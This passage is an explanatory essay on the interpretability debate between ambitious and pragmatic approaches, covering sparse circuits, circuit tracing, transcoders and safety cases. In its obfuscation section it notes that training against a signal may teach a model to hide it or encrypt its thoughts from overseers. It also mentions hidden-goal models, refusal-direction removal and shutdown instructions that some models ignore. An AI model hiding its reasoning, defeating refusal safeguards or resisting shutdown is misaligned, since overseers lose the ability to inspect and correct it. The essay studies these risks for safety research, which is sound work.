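Gao expects understanding to help with debugging and to carry over to future systems. The bracket circuit offers a little evidence for both. It led researchers to a bug they hadn't been looking for, and the same bug appeared in dense models. The dense and sparse models were small and similar in ability, so this doesn't show that understanding will carry over to systems built years from now. But the clearer shutdown instructions didn't work on every model, as Gao would expect of a fix based on a shallow explanation.

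The DeepMind team replies that if dangerous systems arrive soon, they will probably resemble current ones, so studying today's most capable models is a sensible way to prepare. The team doubts that anyone can predict which basic discoveries will apply to later systems, and prefers research that shows results along the way. One critic objected that this reasoning would have steered people away from the most important science, since Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would change the world. Team members disagree about how much curiosity-driven work the field needs, though they think too large a share of researchers already does it.

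Obfuscation is another concern. One reader of Gao's post warned that training against a signal may teach a model to hide it, but thought complete explanations might be more robust, even if developers used them in the same way. Another reader thought the danger was even greater, because a model could in effect encrypt its thoughts so that overseers could not read them. But a model that could do that might also defeat researchers trying to reverse-engineer it, and this possibility led ARC to want explanations built during training. The risk of obfuscation is a reason to hope that complete understanding would be more robust, but no experiment has yet shown that it is.

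### Work that improves a metric without explaining anything

A 2026 forum post, *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, argues that the DeepMind approach combines two conflicting standards: whether researchers have learned something about a model, and whether they have improved a metric such as the rate of deception. Working with a model's internals is slower than treating it as a black box. The author argues that if researchers then compare their results with those of black-box methods, they will keep whatever improved the metric and abandon work that taught them something.

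The post's example is a tool that uses one language model to describe another's activations in plain language. Its developers warn that the descriptions may include information that is not in the activations, and nobody can trace which part of an activation led to which part of a description. A developer could use such a tool to catch bad behaviour and still be wrong about what the activations contain.

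The DeepMind team anticipated some of this criticism. Its proxy tasks can test understanding directly. For example, a model can be trained to have a hidden goal, and researchers who don't know the goal then try to find it. Researchers can also use an explanation to predict the result of an experiment. If a single direction controls refusal, removing that direction should make a model answer harmful requests, and it does. Such tests can refute a wrong explanation, but an explanation that passes them may still be incomplete.

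Researchers pursuing ambitious interpretability also face the temptation to improve a score without learning how the model works. Drori switched to zero ablation because it gave smaller circuits at the same loss, but came to regard those circuits as misleading. Drori concluded that researchers shouldn't aim only for small circuits and low loss.

### Where Anthropic stands

Anthropic's researchers have contributed to both kinds of work. In April 2025 the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, hoped that interpretability would provide something like an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. The company's circuit tracing method follows how features influence one another while a model answers a particular prompt. Gao regards this as ambitious interpretability that gives up some rigour to work on leading models. Researchers at Anthropic also carried out the steering experiment that Nanda uses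 to argue for the pragmatic approach, and the company's fellowship programme supported Drori's criticism of sparse circuits.

Circuit tracing often relies on cross-layer transcoders, additional networks that imitate a model's MLP layers using more readable features. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests them on a toy model whose true mechanism is known. The transcoder could replace a multi-step computation with a sum of single steps that gave the same answers. A researcher might then conclude that a model had gone straight from question to answer when it had computed an intermediate result.

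Work on removing interference weights from dense models has continued in the Transformer Circuits Thread, a series to which Olah contributes. If researchers could identify those weights accurately, they could recover a sparse model from a dense one without sparse training. This is still only a hope, but it would remove one of the DeepMind team's main objections.

### What each side claims about assurance

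Neither side promises a guarantee. Gao writes that fully understanding neural networks might not even be possible, but argues that it is worth trying because success would be very valuable. In the paper on sparse models, he and his colleagues say that safety guarantees from interpretability would require a way to check that an explanation is faithful, and that their own circuits don't fully pass causal scrubbing, one such check. For the most capable models, they suggest training a sparse model to match the large model's behaviour only on a subject such as deception or refusal. A developer could then use the findings in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use.

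Nanda describes the old ambition as reverse-engineering a model so completely that researchers could "say for sure there's no deception there". He now calls this a narrow way to think about interpretability, and says his team's work is not a complete solution and will have to support other safety methods.

In the comments on the DeepMind post, a defender of the pragmatic approach wrote that such work could prevent a catastrophe, though people would not necessarily know beforehand that it would. The critic who had mentioned Newton and Darwin later replied that he wanted more research that would let people know in advance if it worked. The defender had conceded a serious limitation, because a developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know beforehand, and this limitation is the best reason to keep trying for complete understanding.

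But even a perfect score on the metrics Gao proposes would not guarantee that the explanation holds for every input in question, because researchers measure the loss on samples of text. A guarantee would require a proof, and no one on either side claims to be close to one for a large language model.
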